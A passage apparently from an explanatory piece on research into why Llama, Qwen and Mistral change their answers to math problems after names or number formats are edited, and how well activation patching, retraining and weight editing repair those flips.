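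The repairs test the classification, since localized failures should be the easiest to fix. One method added the average difference in activity between original and edited problems, and another retrained a few layers. The best results were 27 of 222 flips corrected in Llama, 14 of 195 in Qwen and 16 of 305 in Mistral. This order is as expected, but Llama had a one-in-three chance of coming first by luck, and its lead over Qwen is small enough to be chance. The figures also cover only problems that had flipped, so they do not show how many correct answers the repairs spoiled. A third method, which edits MLP weights directly, made Qwen slightly worse.

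Even where patching worked, repairs that apply to all problems at once corrected only about one in eight flips. The patches used activity from the original version of each problem, which a user with only the edited version does not have.

If Llama's failures do pass through a few layers, patching those layers should restore its answers after an untried edit, such as reordering a problem's sentences or changing its units, and patching other layers should help much less. This prediction is untested, since Han and colleagues changed only names and number formats. It also would not identify the problems on which the model's answer will change. For that, their most useful finding is that changing the number format does more harm than changing the names, a behavioural result that can be used without looking inside the model.
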